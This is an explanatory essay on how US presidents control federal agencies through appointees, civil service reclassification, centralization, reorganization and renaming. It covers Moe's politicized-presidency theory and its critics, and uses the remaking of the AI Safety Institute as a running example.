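# Presidential control of federal agencies and the remaking of the US AI Safety Institute

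## How the president, appointees and civil servants share control of US agencies

In 2023 the US Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute to test advanced AI models for dangers. In June 2025, under a new president, the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation without a vote in Congress.

Changes of this sort are common in Washington. A new president inherits departments and agencies that earlier presidents and Congresses built, along with most of their staff. Getting a new law through Congress is slow, so much of what a president does about these agencies happens inside the executive branch. How far a president can go this way depends on who holds the posts in an agency and where the agency got its powers.

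### Appointees and career officials

Political appointees and career officials run federal agencies together. The president or the president's team chooses the appointees, who hold the top posts and normally leave when the administration does. Career officials are the civil servants who work below them. Agencies hire them on merit, and they stay from one administration to the next. In the Commerce Department, the secretary and the heads of the main bureaus are appointees, while nearly all the scientists, engineers and budget staff below them are career officials.

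The most senior appointees need the Senate's consent. They include the cabinet secretaries, who head the departments, and the heads of most major agencies. Nobody seems to have an exact count of these posts. The website PolicyRisk puts them at about 1,200, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found at least 130 Senate-confirmed posts missing from the government's own online list. The president fills a few hundred other posts without Senate approval, mostly on boards and commissions and in the president's own office.

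The Senior Executive Service is the corps of managers just below the top appointees. Most of its members are career officials who won their posts in competition, but a minority are political appointees, known as noncareer senior executives. Formally, the agency appoints them and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel office, approves each appointment in coordination with the White House, according to OPM's *Periodically Listing Updates to Management*.

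Schedule C appointees, named for a list in the civil service rules, fill confidential and policy posts such as chief of staff, policy adviser, communications director and personal assistant to a Senate-confirmed official. *The Politicization of Federal Leadership* reports that, in practice, the White House personnel office selects them and the noncareer executives, consulting the agency to varying degrees. The report is from the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce and wants fewer appointees in it. The figures below for executives and Schedule C appointees come from the Partnership, and the workforce total comes from Fox Business' *Numbers show how much Trump has slashed government workforce*. Both used data from the government's personnel office.

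| Kind of official | Senate vote? | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Senate-confirmed appointee | Yes | About 1,200 posts |
| Presidential appointee without confirmation | No | About 400 posts |
| Noncareer senior executive | No | 770 (January 2026) |
| Schedule C appointee | No | 1,835 (January 2026) |
| Career senior executive | No | 5,837 (January 2026) |
| All civilian employees, appointees included | – | 2,035,344 (January 2026) |

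A president can make more than 4,000 appointments, or about one for every 500 civilian employees. Most other advanced democracies have a few dozen to a few hundred appointees. American appointees are spread more thinly than the US ratio suggests because the workforce total, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration*, excludes the Postal Service, the intelligence agencies, the uniformed military and all contractors.

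These numbers have changed quickly in President Trump's second term. By July 31, 2026, there were 2,928 noncareer executives and Schedule C appointees serving, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Quick exits*, the most in at least 40 years and nearly 400 above the earlier peak under President Clinton. The number of career senior executives fell from 8,127 at the end of the Biden administration to the 5,837 in the table. In January 2026, appointees held 11.7 percent of the filled senior executive posts. Congress capped their share at 10 percent, but the cap counts vacant posts as well as filled ones, so each career executive who leaves raises the appointees' share of filled posts without bringing them closer to the limit.

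Trump has also created two new categories of post. One of them, Schedule G, was created in July 2025 and has no cap on the number of posts. It is for people in policy work who will generally leave with the president who appointed them, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). Newhouse (2026) reported in October, in *Trump quietly hired political appointees under a new job classification*, that the administration had begun to use Schedule G.

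The other category, Schedule Policy/Career, applies to career officials. In June 2026 Trump moved about 8,000 senior posts into it. The people in these posts keep their career status, and agencies will still hire on merit, but managers can now dismiss them at will. The White House promises in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that political affiliation will play no part in removals. Bednar (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, doubts this in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*. Bednar reviewed the 229-page list of posts and found that many concern internal management, such as budgets and hiring, which gives the White House influence over an agency's daily work. Commerce was among the five departments with the most posts on the list.

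### From the president to a bureau

The Constitution gives the executive power to the president. On paper, department secretaries answer to the president, and bureau heads answer to the secretaries. James Madison described this in 1789 as a "chain of dependence" that runs from the lowest officers up to the president, and from the president to the public. The Supreme Court majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) relied heavily on this idea when it held that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, even though Congress had protected them from removal without cause. *A President Unbound* points out that the Court left open whether Congress may still protect ordinary civil servants. Wagner (2026), in *Judge*, reported in October that Jesse Furman, a federal district judge, had since sided with the employees and rejected the administration's argument that the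 civil service statute usurps presidential power.

A president cannot supervise some two million people through cabinet secretaries alone, so the modern presidency has its own staff. The Executive Office of the President, which Franklin Roosevelt established in 1939, includes the White House staff, the National Security Council and several policy offices. The most important part for the agencies is usually the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which has a staff of 518, according to Bednar. OMB assembles the budget that the president sends to Congress, and after Congress has approved the money, it controls how fast agencies may spend it. It also reviews what agencies propose to tell Congress. For decades, one branch of OMB has reviewed executive agencies' economically significant rules before they take effect, and in 2025 Trump extended this review to many regulators that had not been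 subject to it. Agencies must now also submit hiring plans, with quarterly updates, to OMB and the personnel office, according to FedManager's *Federal Workforce Cuts Beating Administration Goals; Agencies to Review Senior Executive Staffing*.

Presidents and department heads usually instruct officials through directives, which are written orders. Executive orders and memoranda are the familiar types. The reclassification of the 8,000 posts is a documented example. Agency heads propose posts to the director of the personnel office, who recommends them to the president. Trump signed the order on June 3, 2026. Its text, the White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026), gave agency heads seven days to notify the people concerned and change their records. On June 8 the personnel director, Scott Kupor, relayed the order to every department and agency head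 in a memorandum, *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*. Within the Commerce Department, the instruction had to reach the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the AI center. NIST's list has four job descriptions, all for policy advisers. The order did not reclassify NIST's scientists, but it did reclassify some epidemiologists and physicians at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

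An order like that is easy to carry out and check, because a post is either on the list or not. An order about substance is much harder to send down. If a secretary tells a testing laboratory to worry less about one kind of risk and more about another, someone there still has to decide which experiments to drop and how to word the results. At each step down the chain, the people receiving the instruction know more about the work than those who sent it.

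The secretary does more than pass on the president's orders. Congress often grants a power specifically to the head of a department, and the June order, like most executive orders, contains a clause that preserves such powers. A president who wants one used in a certain way has to persuade the secretary or replace them.

### Agencies that rest on a statute and offices that do not

NIST is a statutory agency. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, wrote its functions into law, and gave it its present name by law in 1988. A president would need Congress to act to abolish NIST or change its legal name.

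Inside such an agency, however, there are many offices that no statute mentions. A secretary or bureau head creates them by internal order, on the strength of the general powers that Congress gave the department, and can merge, rename or close them in the same way. The AI Safety Institute began like this. Its founders could act within months because they did not have to wait for a bill, and for the same reason their successors had no bill to repeal. The office had no legal powers of its own beyond those of NIST and the department. (The precise limits on each of these tools are a matter of some legal detail.)

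Congress still has influence over an office of this kind, most reliably through funding. Most agencies depend on appropriations that run out unless Congress renews them, and committees can attach conditions to the money or leave a program out. Congress can also write an office into law, which fixes its name and duties until a later Congress changes them. It can exercise oversight without passing a law. Committees hold hearings and demand documents, GAO audits programs, and senators can press nominees for commitments before voting to confirm them.

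Congress can give an agency power more easily than it can take it back, a problem Justice Neil Gorsuch described as a ratchet in a separate opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Congress can grant the power by a simple majority if the president agrees. Taking it back against the president's wishes requires two-thirds of both chambers, because a president who values the power will veto the bill. An annual budget is different, since the president needs Congress to pass something. Members of Congress who dislike what a president has done to an office will therefore probably use its funding before they try to rewrite its legal basis.

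### The case for control and the case for insulation

Some conflicts between a president and the civil service are good-faith disagreements, not sabotage or a purge. A president has four years to keep campaign promises. Career officials work under statutes passed by earlier Congresses and follow the standards of their professions, and they have often seen similar ideas fail. For example, if a president campaigned on faster AI development, an appointee may see a long safety evaluation as a delay that voters rejected, while the evaluator may see it as the same test they would have run under any administration.

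Supporters of presidential control argue that voters choose the president, but have nobody to reward or punish for decisions made by officials who do not answer to the president. Chief Justice Roberts's opinion in *Slaughter* centers on the argument that the public knows whom to blame when one person is in charge. The administration has applied the same reasoning to career staff. In *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2025), published in the Federal Register, the personnel office argued that strong job protection lets employees put their own political preferences ahead of the elected president's agenda, though it granted that most do their jobs faithfully.

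The figures in the White House's June 2026 order support the democratic argument less than they appear to. Barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct, and only a quarter believe they could remove a serious underperformer. These are real complaints about management, but they do not show how often career officials resist a president's policies, which is what the argument depends on.

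The case for insulating officials from political control rests on expertise and continuity. The personnel office made this case under President Biden in the Federal Register's *Upholding Civil Service Protections and Merit System Principles* (2024). It argued that career officials have technical knowledge and institutional memory that new appointees may lack, and that they will give frank advice only if they cannot be fired for it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Slaughter* adds that in fields such as nuclear energy, the money supply and product safety, Congress and presidents had long agreed that some choices should not depend wholly on who is in office or who has that person's favor. The Partnership for Public Service's *Precedent abandoned* makes a similar argument about tax collection. It objects to the first political appointees below the Senate-confirmed level at the Internal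 Revenue Service because the agency decides whom to audit, and taxpayers have to believe that politics does not affect those decisions.

Turnover gives the continuity argument some weight, because an agency that relied on appointees for institutional knowledge would keep losing it. About 70 percent of the non-Senate-confirmed appointees recent presidents placed in their first 18 months had never worked in the federal government, and many do not stay long enough to learn. In the first 18 months of Trump's second term, nearly a quarter of these appointees left. At Commerce, 57 left, or 32.4 percent.

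Elena Kagan observed as a law professor in 2001 that shielding officials from the president tends to increase Congress's authority over them, a drawback that defenders of such protection tend to overlook. The *Slaughter* majority quoted her remark, although she had joined Sotomayor's dissent. An official whom the president cannot control may answer to a congressional committee chair instead. This matters more for independent commissions than for a chemist or software tester several levels down, whose work few members of Congress will ever follow. Gorsuch voted with the majority on removal but warned that elections cannot be the only check, because the agencies a president now controls also write binding rules and decide cases.

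How much influence a president should have over an official's decision depends largely on what the official is deciding. It seems reasonable for an election to affect priorities, such as whether the government assigns its limited testing staff to cyberattacks, biological weapons or foreign AI models. But whether a given model can help someone build a weapon is a matter of measurement, and the result should be the same whoever is president. In a testing body, the same small staff handles both kinds of question.

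## Moe's argument that presidents politicize and centralize

In 1985 Terry Moe, a political scientist now at Stanford University, tried to explain why presidents who agreed on little else treated the executive branch in much the same way. They added appointees or chose them for loyalty, which Moe called politicization, and moved decisions from the agencies to the White House, which he called centralization. In "The Politicized Presidency", a chapter of Chubb and Peterson's *The New Direction in American Politics*, he argued that almost any president would do the same, because the public expects far more of presidents than their formal powers allow them to deliver. Many scholars of public administration considered both practices mistakes.

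### The budget office and neutral competence

Moe drew much of his evidence from the history of the Bureau of the Budget, which became OMB in 1970. Congress created the bureau in 1921 and placed it in the Treasury. In 1939 it moved to the new Executive Office of the President, after a committee advising Franklin Roosevelt concluded that "the president needs help." According to Pfiffner's *OMB*, the bureau then became established as the president's general staff. Its career officials had a reputation for being expert and nonpartisan.

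Hugh Heclo, another political scientist, defended that tradition, usually called neutral competence, in a 1975 article on the budget office. In a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he defined it as "giving one's cooperation and best independent judgment of the issues to partisan bosses" while staying uncommitted enough to do the same for their successors. A budget examiner who meets this standard will help a president cut a program the examiner admires, and will also tell the president if the promised savings are not real. Heclo was writing soon after Nixon had put political allies in the office's top posts, and he feared that a staff too closely identified with one president would be less useful to the next.

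Rourke, who studied the same conflict, observed that presidents with modest ambitions for change have been the most willing to accept neutral competence. Lyndon Johnson had large ambitions, and the established bureaucracy played only a secondary part in designing and running his War on Poverty.

### Nixon's turn from legislation to administration

John F. Kennedy reportedly once told a caller, "I agree with you, but I don't know if the government will." Richard Nathan used the remark in *The "Administrative Presidency"* (1976) to introduce the question of whether and how a president should control the bureaucracy. Nathan had seen one attempt during Nixon's first term, when he was an assistant director of the budget office and then a senior official in the health and welfare department. His book about it, *The Plot That Failed* (1975), describes what he called the administrative presidency,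 in which a president pursues policy by controlling the agencies instead of seeking new laws.

Statecraft's *What Trump Can Learn From Nixon*, a review of the book in a newsletter about how government works, retells the story. Nixon started conventionally in 1969, picking cabinet secretaries who would please the regions and factions of his party. He reportedly had not met two of them before the election. The secretaries chose their own subordinates while the White House worked on bills. But the Democratic Congress blocked much of the legislation, and the secretaries increasingly took their departments' side. John Ehrlichman, Nixon's domestic adviser, complained that they "go off and marry the natives."

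The White House responded by building a staff to manage the departments. Ehrlichman's Domestic Council set up interagency working groups that met for five or six hours a day over two and a half months. The budget office grew to 700 people. White House aides began dealing directly with officials well below the secretaries, which caused a good deal of trouble. The administration announced policies and then reversed them. Walter Hickel, the interior secretary, said he received letters opposing his proposals from people he had never heard of. Career officials who took calls from White House aides gained a direct channel to the White House, which made them harder for their secretaries to manage. Meanwhile the aides spent their time on routine administration, and Nathan wrote that "as the White House staff grew, its general caliber declined."

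For his second term, Nixon planned instead to put trusted lieutenants with no national reputation in direct charge of the main domestic agencies and have the White House staff let them run those agencies. Ehrlichman described the sort of person he wanted: "When we say jump, they will only ask how high?" Nixon also tried to cut programs by refusing to spend money that Congress had appropriated. By the spring of 1973, the Watergate scandal had overwhelmed both efforts. Because the plan for the agencies barely got started, Nathan's account is better evidence about the problems of running departments from the White House than about what loyal appointees could have achieved. His 1983 book, *The Administrative Presidency*, extended the account to Ronald Reagan.

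### Moe's explanation

Nathan described what one administration learned by trial and error, while Moe used four terms to explain why so many administrations went the same way. Galvin (2014) defends this framework and sets it out clearly in *Presidents as Agents of Change*. Structures are the arrangements a president inherits, including agencies, staffs, rules and routines. Incentives are the president's reasons for wanting those arrangements to work differently. Resources are the means of changing them, chiefly the power to appoint people and manage the executive branch. Congruence is the fit between structures and incentives. When the fit is poor, as it usually is, presidents use whatever resources they have to improve it.

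In Lewis's (2009) summary, Moe argues that voters hold the president accountable for the performance of the whole government, including agencies over which the president has little practical control. A president's re-election, reputation and place in history all depend on looking like an effective leader. Presidents therefore need agencies to respond to their political needs within a few years.

The inherited agencies rarely fit this need. Earlier presidents and Congresses designed them for other purposes, and career officials have their own views of the work. A president might like to redesign the whole system, but that would take legislation, time and political support, all of them scarce. Appointments and the White House staff are much easier to change. Moe concludes that presidents concentrate on these because they are within reach, even where another reform would do more good. Lewis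 notes that Moe's example of an arrangement that suits presidents was the White House Office, where everyone serves at the president's pleasure. The Bureau of the Budget suited them less well.

Moe argued that presidents want what he called responsive competence, meaning skill used to serve the president's aims. They avoid incompetent loyalists when they can, but even a brilliant analysis is of little political use if it arrives too late or answers a question the president did not ask. When presidents have to trade responsiveness against expertise, Moe expected them to give up some expertise.

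Moe's argument applies to presidents of either party. Democrats and Republicans want different policies, but voters expect the same things of them as presidents, and they have the same powers of appointment. Galvin quotes Moe's later description of presidents as "generic types rooted in an institutional system." The history of the budget office fits this quite well. By Moe's account, Kennedy and Johnson, both Democrats, often bypassed it and turned to political advisers, while Nixon and Reagan, both Republicans, put partisans in charge of it.

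Moe also expected each president's changes to affect the next one. Any one president's steps are "halting, highly imperfect, and nowhere near sufficient," but they accumulate. If a president sets up a White House office for domestic policy, lobbyists and members of Congress learn to take their business there, and the next president inherits both the office and the expectation that it will have answers. Closing it would mean giving up a tool that the previous president had. Moe's approach departed from that of Richard Neustadt, then the most influential scholar of the presidency, whose followers mostly studied how presidents bargain within surroundings they cannot change.

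Moe's reply to the complaint that politicization damages the government was that critics should also consider what a neutral bureaucracy would mean for presidents. It would leave them weak, according to graduate students' notes on the chapter in Wikisum's *Moe. 1985. The politicized presidency*. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks presidents will stop politicizing agencies if someone explains the damage to them, but it does not show that politicization makes the public better off. Moe's argument is about what presidents have reason to do, which can differ from what is good for the country.

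### What would count against Moe

The starting premise has some support. *Presidential Expectations Gap*, a book based on five original surveys, found that the public expects too much of presidents and that this expectations gap lowers their approval ratings and chances of re-election.

The gap is between what people expect of a president and what they think they get. The surveys do not show that this gap causes presidents to politicize agencies, so that part of the argument needs other evidence.

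If Moe is right, politicization and centralization should both grow over the decades as expectations of presidents grow. They should also increase whenever a president takes over agencies whose work conflicts with the president's aims, often after a change of party. Presidents would start where change is easiest, with the White House staff and the budget office, and then move on to appointed posts in the agencies. By this reasoning, an office that no statute mentions, like the AI Safety Institute, is an easier target than the statutory agency that houses it. Presidents would make these changes despite the resulting loss of expertise and institutional memory.

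Each of these expectations could turn out to be wrong. Centralization might rise and fall with no trend, or one party might do much more of it than the other. Presidents might also politicize agencies that already agree with them. That would suggest another motive, and Lewis points to patronage, the need to find jobs for campaign workers and party allies. Patronage appointees can weaken a president's control if they do not know how to manage an agency.

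Congruence is also hard to observe. Researchers cannot test Moe's argument by inferring a poor fit from the fact that a president politicized an agency. They need a separate measure of fit, such as the policy views of the agency's staff before the president took office. Moe's claim about accumulation is even harder to establish because it requires showing that a president would have acted differently if earlier presidents had. Galvin recommends searching the archives to learn which options presidents considered, rejected or never thought of.

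In 2004, Galvin and Shogan found politicization and centralization among presidents before the modern era, when the public expected less of the office and the executive branch was small. If they are right, modern expectations cannot be the whole cause. Moe could answer that presidents have always wanted control, and that modern expectations explain how much effort they now put into getting it. That answer is plausible, but it makes the theory less distinctive.

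### The budget office under Roosevelt and Truman

Moe treated neutral competence and responsiveness as a trade-off for presidents. Wolf (1999), in *Neutral and Responsive Competence*, tested this on the Bureau of the Budget from 1939 to 1948, under Roosevelt and Truman. Moe had described these as years of frustration, because the bureau existed to save money while both presidents wanted expensive new programs. In his account, they relied on it only because they had no alternative.

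Wolf studied the historical record and reached a different conclusion. Both presidents expanded the bureau and gave it more authority, and they regularly asked its professionals for advice on policy as well as administration. Presidents do not usually expand an agency they find unhelpful. Wolf also did not find that the bureau's expertise or neutrality suffered as it became more responsive. In 2004 Matthew Dickinson and Andrew Rudalevige also argued that the budget office had once given presidents both responsiveness and competence.

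Wolf's case weakens the idea that the trade-off is unavoidable more than it weakens the prediction that presidents will act as if it were. The case covers one agency over about a decade, when the agency was new to the president's service and growing quickly, and later presidents did turn to political staff. Still, if one agency combined the two qualities, then how an agency is organized must matter, as well as what presidents want from it.

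OMB's career staff also remain useful to presidents who prize loyalty. The office's employees are still overwhelmingly civil servants, as Rudalevige notes in *'The instruments with which to work'*. Russell Vought, who has run the office for Trump in both terms, has argued that its career staff have to keep the departments moving in the right direction because cabinet secretaries travel so often.

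### Rudalevige's test of centralization

Moe wrote that the institutional presidency was "destined to develop in a particular way over time." In *Managing the President's Program*, Rudalevige (2002) took this to mean that the White House would draft a growing share of presidents' proposals to Congress, and set out to measure whether it did.

Rudalevige's alternative starts from a president's need to know what a policy will do and who will support it. Departments have the technical knowledge and often have a draft ready, but their advice may reflect their own interests. White House aides are loyal and politically alert, but they know less about the subject and have limited time. Rudalevige compares the president to a company deciding whether to make a part or buy it. The president will use whichever source provides reliable information for the least time and management effort, and that choice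 can change from one bill to the next. He calls this contingent centralization.

Four proposals show why he doubted that White House control had grown steadily. In 1954 the health and welfare department drafted Dwight Eisenhower's expansion of Social Security, and in 1993 a White House task force drafted Bill Clinton's health plan. Those two cases fit the usual story of growing control. But in 1958 Eisenhower had his science adviser's office draft the plan for NASA and gave the Defense Department very little time to comment, and in 1995 Clinton left a bill on retirement accounts to the Labor Department.

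For a systematic test, Rudalevige searched the published papers of presidents from 1949 to 1996 and found 2,796 messages to Congress containing 6,926 proposals. He drew a random sample of nearly 400 messages, spread across the administrations, and used archives and other records to trace the origin of each. He then placed each one on a scale from departmental products, through mixtures, to White House products. Most proposals had several authors, so he coded them by who was mainly responsible for the final form.

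He analyzed the results with an ordered probit, a statistical model for outcomes that fall into ranked categories. In this model, the underlying tendency to centralize is a weighted sum of the conditions around a proposal, plus random variation. The proposal moves up a category each time the tendency passes a threshold. Fitting the model estimates each condition's weight while holding the others constant.

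| Condition | Effect on centralization |
|---|---|
| The policy is new | Higher |
| It cuts across several departments | Higher |
| It would reorganize the government | Higher |
| The White House has more policy staff | Higher |
| The proposal is more complex | Lower |
| The president's party controls Congress | Lower |
| Passage of time | Little evidence of an increase |

The factors in the top three rows were the strongest predictors. The result for party control follows from the argument about information. When the president's party runs Congress, the president has more reason to trust the expertise of congressional staff and of departments that also answer to Congress.

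Rudalevige also found that proposals from the White House did worse in Congress, in a similar analysis that allowed for party strength, ideological distance, the president's popularity and several other factors. He suggests that White House staff find it hard to see a bill as legislators do, and that drafting it centrally cuts out the usual contacts between departments and congressional committees. Some of the difference may come from the subject matter, since presidents centralize the cross-cutting proposals that Congress finds hardest to handle, and statistical controls may not fully remove that effect.

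Rudalevige's finding on time is the most serious evidence against Moe's stronger claim, but it has limits. Rudalevige studied proposals for legislation, while much of Moe's argument concerns how presidents run the agencies, and Rudalevige acknowledges that bills are not the only test. His model also holds the size of the White House policy staff constant. If Moe is right that presidents build up staff and then use it, controlling for staff removes part of the trend Moe predicted. But Rudalevige's review of the historical accounts of each administration found no clear upward trend either. The evidence best fits the weaker version of Moe's theory, in which presidents respond to similar pressures in similar ways but the pressures vary.

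### Whether the two strategies work together

Nathan wrote that "the President must choose" between the two strategies, because a secretary whom White House aides keep overruling cannot run a department, however loyal. Moe disagreed when an interviewer put this to him in Statecraft's *The Strongman Presidency*. He said that presidents have done both for decades and that he saw no reason for the two strategies to conflict. White House councils bring in people and information from the agencies so that the president's staff can make decisions, which loyal appointees in the agencies then carry out.

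William Howell, Moe's co-author and a political scientist at Johns Hopkins, was more cautious in the same interview. A president who moves too much work into the White House brings the bureaucracy there too, and eventually needs more staff to supervise the people doing it. Choosing appointees for loyalty can reduce expertise, because the appointees may know less and career officials have less reason to develop skills that nobody will use.

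Moe and Nathan may disagree less than they seem to. Nixon's troubles came when his aides bypassed the secretaries and managed daily business themselves, which a president can avoid while still politicizing and centralizing. Rudalevige's model suggests that the two strategies may partly substitute for each other, since a president who has already filled a department with trusted people has less need to draft its policies in the White House. *A theory of presidential centralization with politicization (2025)* notes that most earlier research had treated the two informally or separately, and offers a formal model of them together.

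Bottlenecks can also form under a loyal secretary. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, required special approval for department contracts above $100,000. According to the Statecraft review, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, part of Commerce, could not function properly while 200 of its contracts awaited approval.

### Moe's revision of his own theory

Moe has since given up the idea that the same logic covers both parties equally. In *The strongman presidency and the two logics of presidential power* (Howell 2023), he and Howell keep the 1985 argument as a "symmetric" logic that applies to every president, and add an asymmetric one. They argue that most of the administrative state embodies progressive values, and that Democratic presidents want more control over it but broadly accept its existence, while Republican presidents have claimed increasingly extreme powers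 to cut it back or sabotage it. They develop the argument at book length in *Trajectory of power* (Howell and Moe 2025), where they accept that for much of the twentieth century presidents of both parties pursued power in similar ways and almost always within democratic bounds.

The Statecraft interview dates the split to the 1970s. Conservatives wanted to shrink agencies but lacked the votes to repeal the laws authorizing them, so they turned to the presidency. Under Reagan, Justice Department lawyers developed the unitary executive theory, which holds that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president personally.

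The revision changes the original theory more than it may seem to. In Moe's 1985 account, presidents wanted responsive competence and accepted some loss of expertise in exchange for control. A president who wants an agency to do less of its job has little use for its competence and may not mind losing it. Evidence that an agency performs worse under loyal appointees would then mean different things depending on what the president wanted from it.

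The parties may not divide so neatly. In *Is Trump redirecting or deconstructing the administrative state?* (Grossmann 2025), Nicholas Jacobs and Sidney Milkis argue that scholars have overestimated conservative efforts to shrink the government and underestimated how far conservatives use it for their own ends. The second Trump administration has closed agencies and fired thousands of employees, but it has also used federal power to speed up deportations and pressure universities, which requires agencies that work. The Statecraft interviewer also pointed out that many procedures that slow agencies down came from the left or from nonpartisan movements, and Howell agreed that excessive procedure is a problem.

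Lewis (2026), in *President Trump and the Federal Personnel System*, asks whether theories like Moe's could have predicted Trump's second term. He thinks much of it fits ordinary presidential politics, but that Trump's willingness to disregard laws he considers unconstitutional looks new. Moynihan, in *The Personalist Presidency*, sees a sharper break. He writes that presidents used to value both loyalty and competence, while the number of appointees rose slowly, from about 3,000 in 1990 to about 4,000. He thinks that balance is gone.

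In Moe's terms, the president's resources have probably changed most. His theory assumed that civil service law made most career posts hard for presidents to control, so they worked around the law. The Trump administration has treated those limits as negotiable. On his first day back in office, Trump ordered cuts in the number of executive posts reserved for career officials. He also disbanded the boards that select career executives, which were to be re-formed with an appointee chairing each. The administration has also asked job applicants to write short essays on their favorite Trump executive order.

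Appointing people does not guarantee their loyalty, however. Lewis notes that in Trump's first term, people he had chosen himself resisted him just as often as the "deep state" he blamed.

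## What the law lets a president change without Congress

The resources in Moe's theory are mostly legal powers, each with its own source and limits. A president can issue a directive in an afternoon but needs Congress to merge two departments. Most of the current lawsuits concern actions between these two extremes, which the administration calls ordinary management and its opponents call rewriting a statute.

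### Reorganization

For about half a century, presidents could restructure agencies without getting an ordinary bill through Congress. Congress gave nine presidents, beginning with Herbert Hoover in 1932, temporary power to submit reorganization plans, which could move, merge or abolish agencies. Under most versions of the law, a plan took effect after a waiting period, typically 60 days, unless Congress voted it down. Presidents submitted 126 plans, of which 93 took effect and Congress rejected 33, according to Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's dissent from the Supreme Court's *Trump v. American Federation of Government Employees* (2025). Richard Nixon used plans in 1970 to create the Environmental Protection Agency and to turn the Bureau of the Budget into OMB.

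The arrangement relied on the legislative veto, which let one or both chambers cancel an executive decision without the president's signature. The Supreme Court struck down this kind of veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, the immigration service had suspended his deportation, and the House had passed a resolution overriding the suspension. The Court held that a vote that changes a person's legal rights is legislation, so both chambers must pass it and the president must have a chance to veto it. The legislative veto in the reorganization law had the same defect.

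Congress rewrote the law in November 1984. Under the old rules, a plan took effect if Congress did nothing. Now both chambers had to approve each plan by a joint resolution, which the president then had to sign. This weaker power expired at the end of the year, and Congress has not renewed it. George W. Bush, Barack Obama and Trump, in his first term, asked Congress to restore it. Obama wanted it in 2012 to consolidate several business and trade agencies.

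Trump's allies in Congress tried again in 2025 to restore the president's reorganization power. A House bill to do so, the Reorganizing Government Act, had not become law when Jackson wrote that July. A Senate committee also put the power into a draft of that summer's large domestic policy bill. The final version left it out but provided money for finding efficiencies in the executive branch. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

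The administration has reorganized agencies without this power. In February 2025 Trump ordered nearly all of them to prepare large layoffs and send reorganization plans to OMB. A follow-up memorandum called for the "maximum elimination of functions that are not statutorily mandated." Unions, cities and nonprofits sued, arguing that layoffs on this scale amounted to a restructuring that only Congress could authorize. The administration said it was using its existing power over staffing. Susan Illston, a federal district judge in California, found that the challengers would probably win and blocked the order in May.

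On July 8, 2025, the Supreme Court lifted the block. It found that the order was probably lawful but took no view on whether any agency's plan was legal. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result because the order told agencies to plan "consistent with applicable law," which left Illston free to examine the plans. Justice Jackson objected that Illston had reviewed more than 1,400 pages of sworn statements before reaching a conclusion that the justices dismissed in one line.

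The ruling did not give presidents a general power to reorganize. As Jackson pointed out, nobody in the case claimed that a president may restructure the government without Congress. The parties disagreed about whether Trump was doing so.

Illston soon ordered the government to hand over the plans, but an appeals court paused that order within a week, according to SCOTUSblog. In September 2025 Illston let the case go forward. In January 2026 the coalition asked to add the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) as a defendant because of staff cuts there, Law360 reported. According to AFGE, the federal employees' union that leads the coalition, Illston ruled on September 11, 2026, that the Department of Homeland Security had broken the law by taking control of staffing at FEMA and pushing a plan to eliminate roughly half of the agency's jobs. Illston also penalized the government because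 officials had deleted messages about the cuts. By the end of September the two sides were discussing a settlement.

FEMA has legal protection that most offices lack. After Hurricane Katrina, Congress barred the secretary of homeland security from substantially reducing the agency's functions or its capacity to perform them.

Department secretaries can still reorganize a good deal on their own. An old statute lets every department head make rules for how the department distributes and performs its business. The commerce secretary has even more authority under a reorganization plan that Harry Truman submitted in 1950. The plan transferred nearly all the functions of the department's bureaus and officers to the secretary, who may delegate them to others in the department. These powers let a commerce secretary create, move or close an office inside NIST, but the secretary must still carry out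 any duty that Congress assigned to NIST.

Congress also limits reorganizations through funding. For many years the annual law that funds Commerce has required the department to notify the appropriations committees 15 days before it redirects money to reorganize or rename an office. The department does not need the committees' approval, and after *Chadha* Congress cannot give a committee a binding veto, but departments usually listen to the committees that write their budgets. A suit over the Agriculture Department's plan to move Washington staff to regional hubs may show how much force such clauses have. The unions in the case argue that the current appropriations law bars the move without congressional approval. As of early October 2026, the judge had paused the relocation deadlines but had not ruled on an injunction, according to AFGE.

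The next secretary can reverse an internal reorganization with another order, but that does not bring back the people who left. Lawsuits can be too slow to help. Unions challenged the dismantling of the foreign aid agency USAID in early 2025, arguing that a president cannot close an agency that Congress created and funded. A judge dismissed the case that July for lack of jurisdiction. The appeals court heard arguments in April 2026 and had not ruled by early October.

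### Renaming

Only Congress can replace a name that it has written into law, as it did with NIST's. Other statutes use that name when they give the agency powers, duties and money. A president can, however, authorize a secondary title without a new law. Trump's order of September 5, 2025, lets the Defense Department call itself the "Department of War" in public statements, at ceremonies and in documents that have no statutory role. The secretary may also sign letters as secretary of war. The order requires other agencies to accept the title.

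The order did not change the department's legal name, which dates from a 1949 statute. Under the order, the statutory name controls until Congress changes it, and the secretary had to recommend what a permanent change would require. When unions sued in 2026 over a directive to cancel their contracts on 24 hours' notice, the defendant was still the Department of Defense. A later president could withdraw the secondary title with a one-sentence order, and the main cost would be new signs and stationery.

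No statute set the AI Safety Institute's name, so a later commerce secretary can rename the office again just as easily. A new name does not change the office's legal powers. It may or may not signal a real change in the office's work, and the only way to find out is to look at what the staff do afterwards.

### Directives

Executive orders and presidential memoranda have the same legal force when they rest on the same authority. They differ mostly in procedure. An executive order normally goes through review by OMB and the Justice Department and appears in the Federal Register, while a president can issue a memorandum with less formality. Department heads issue their own orders, which bind only their departments.

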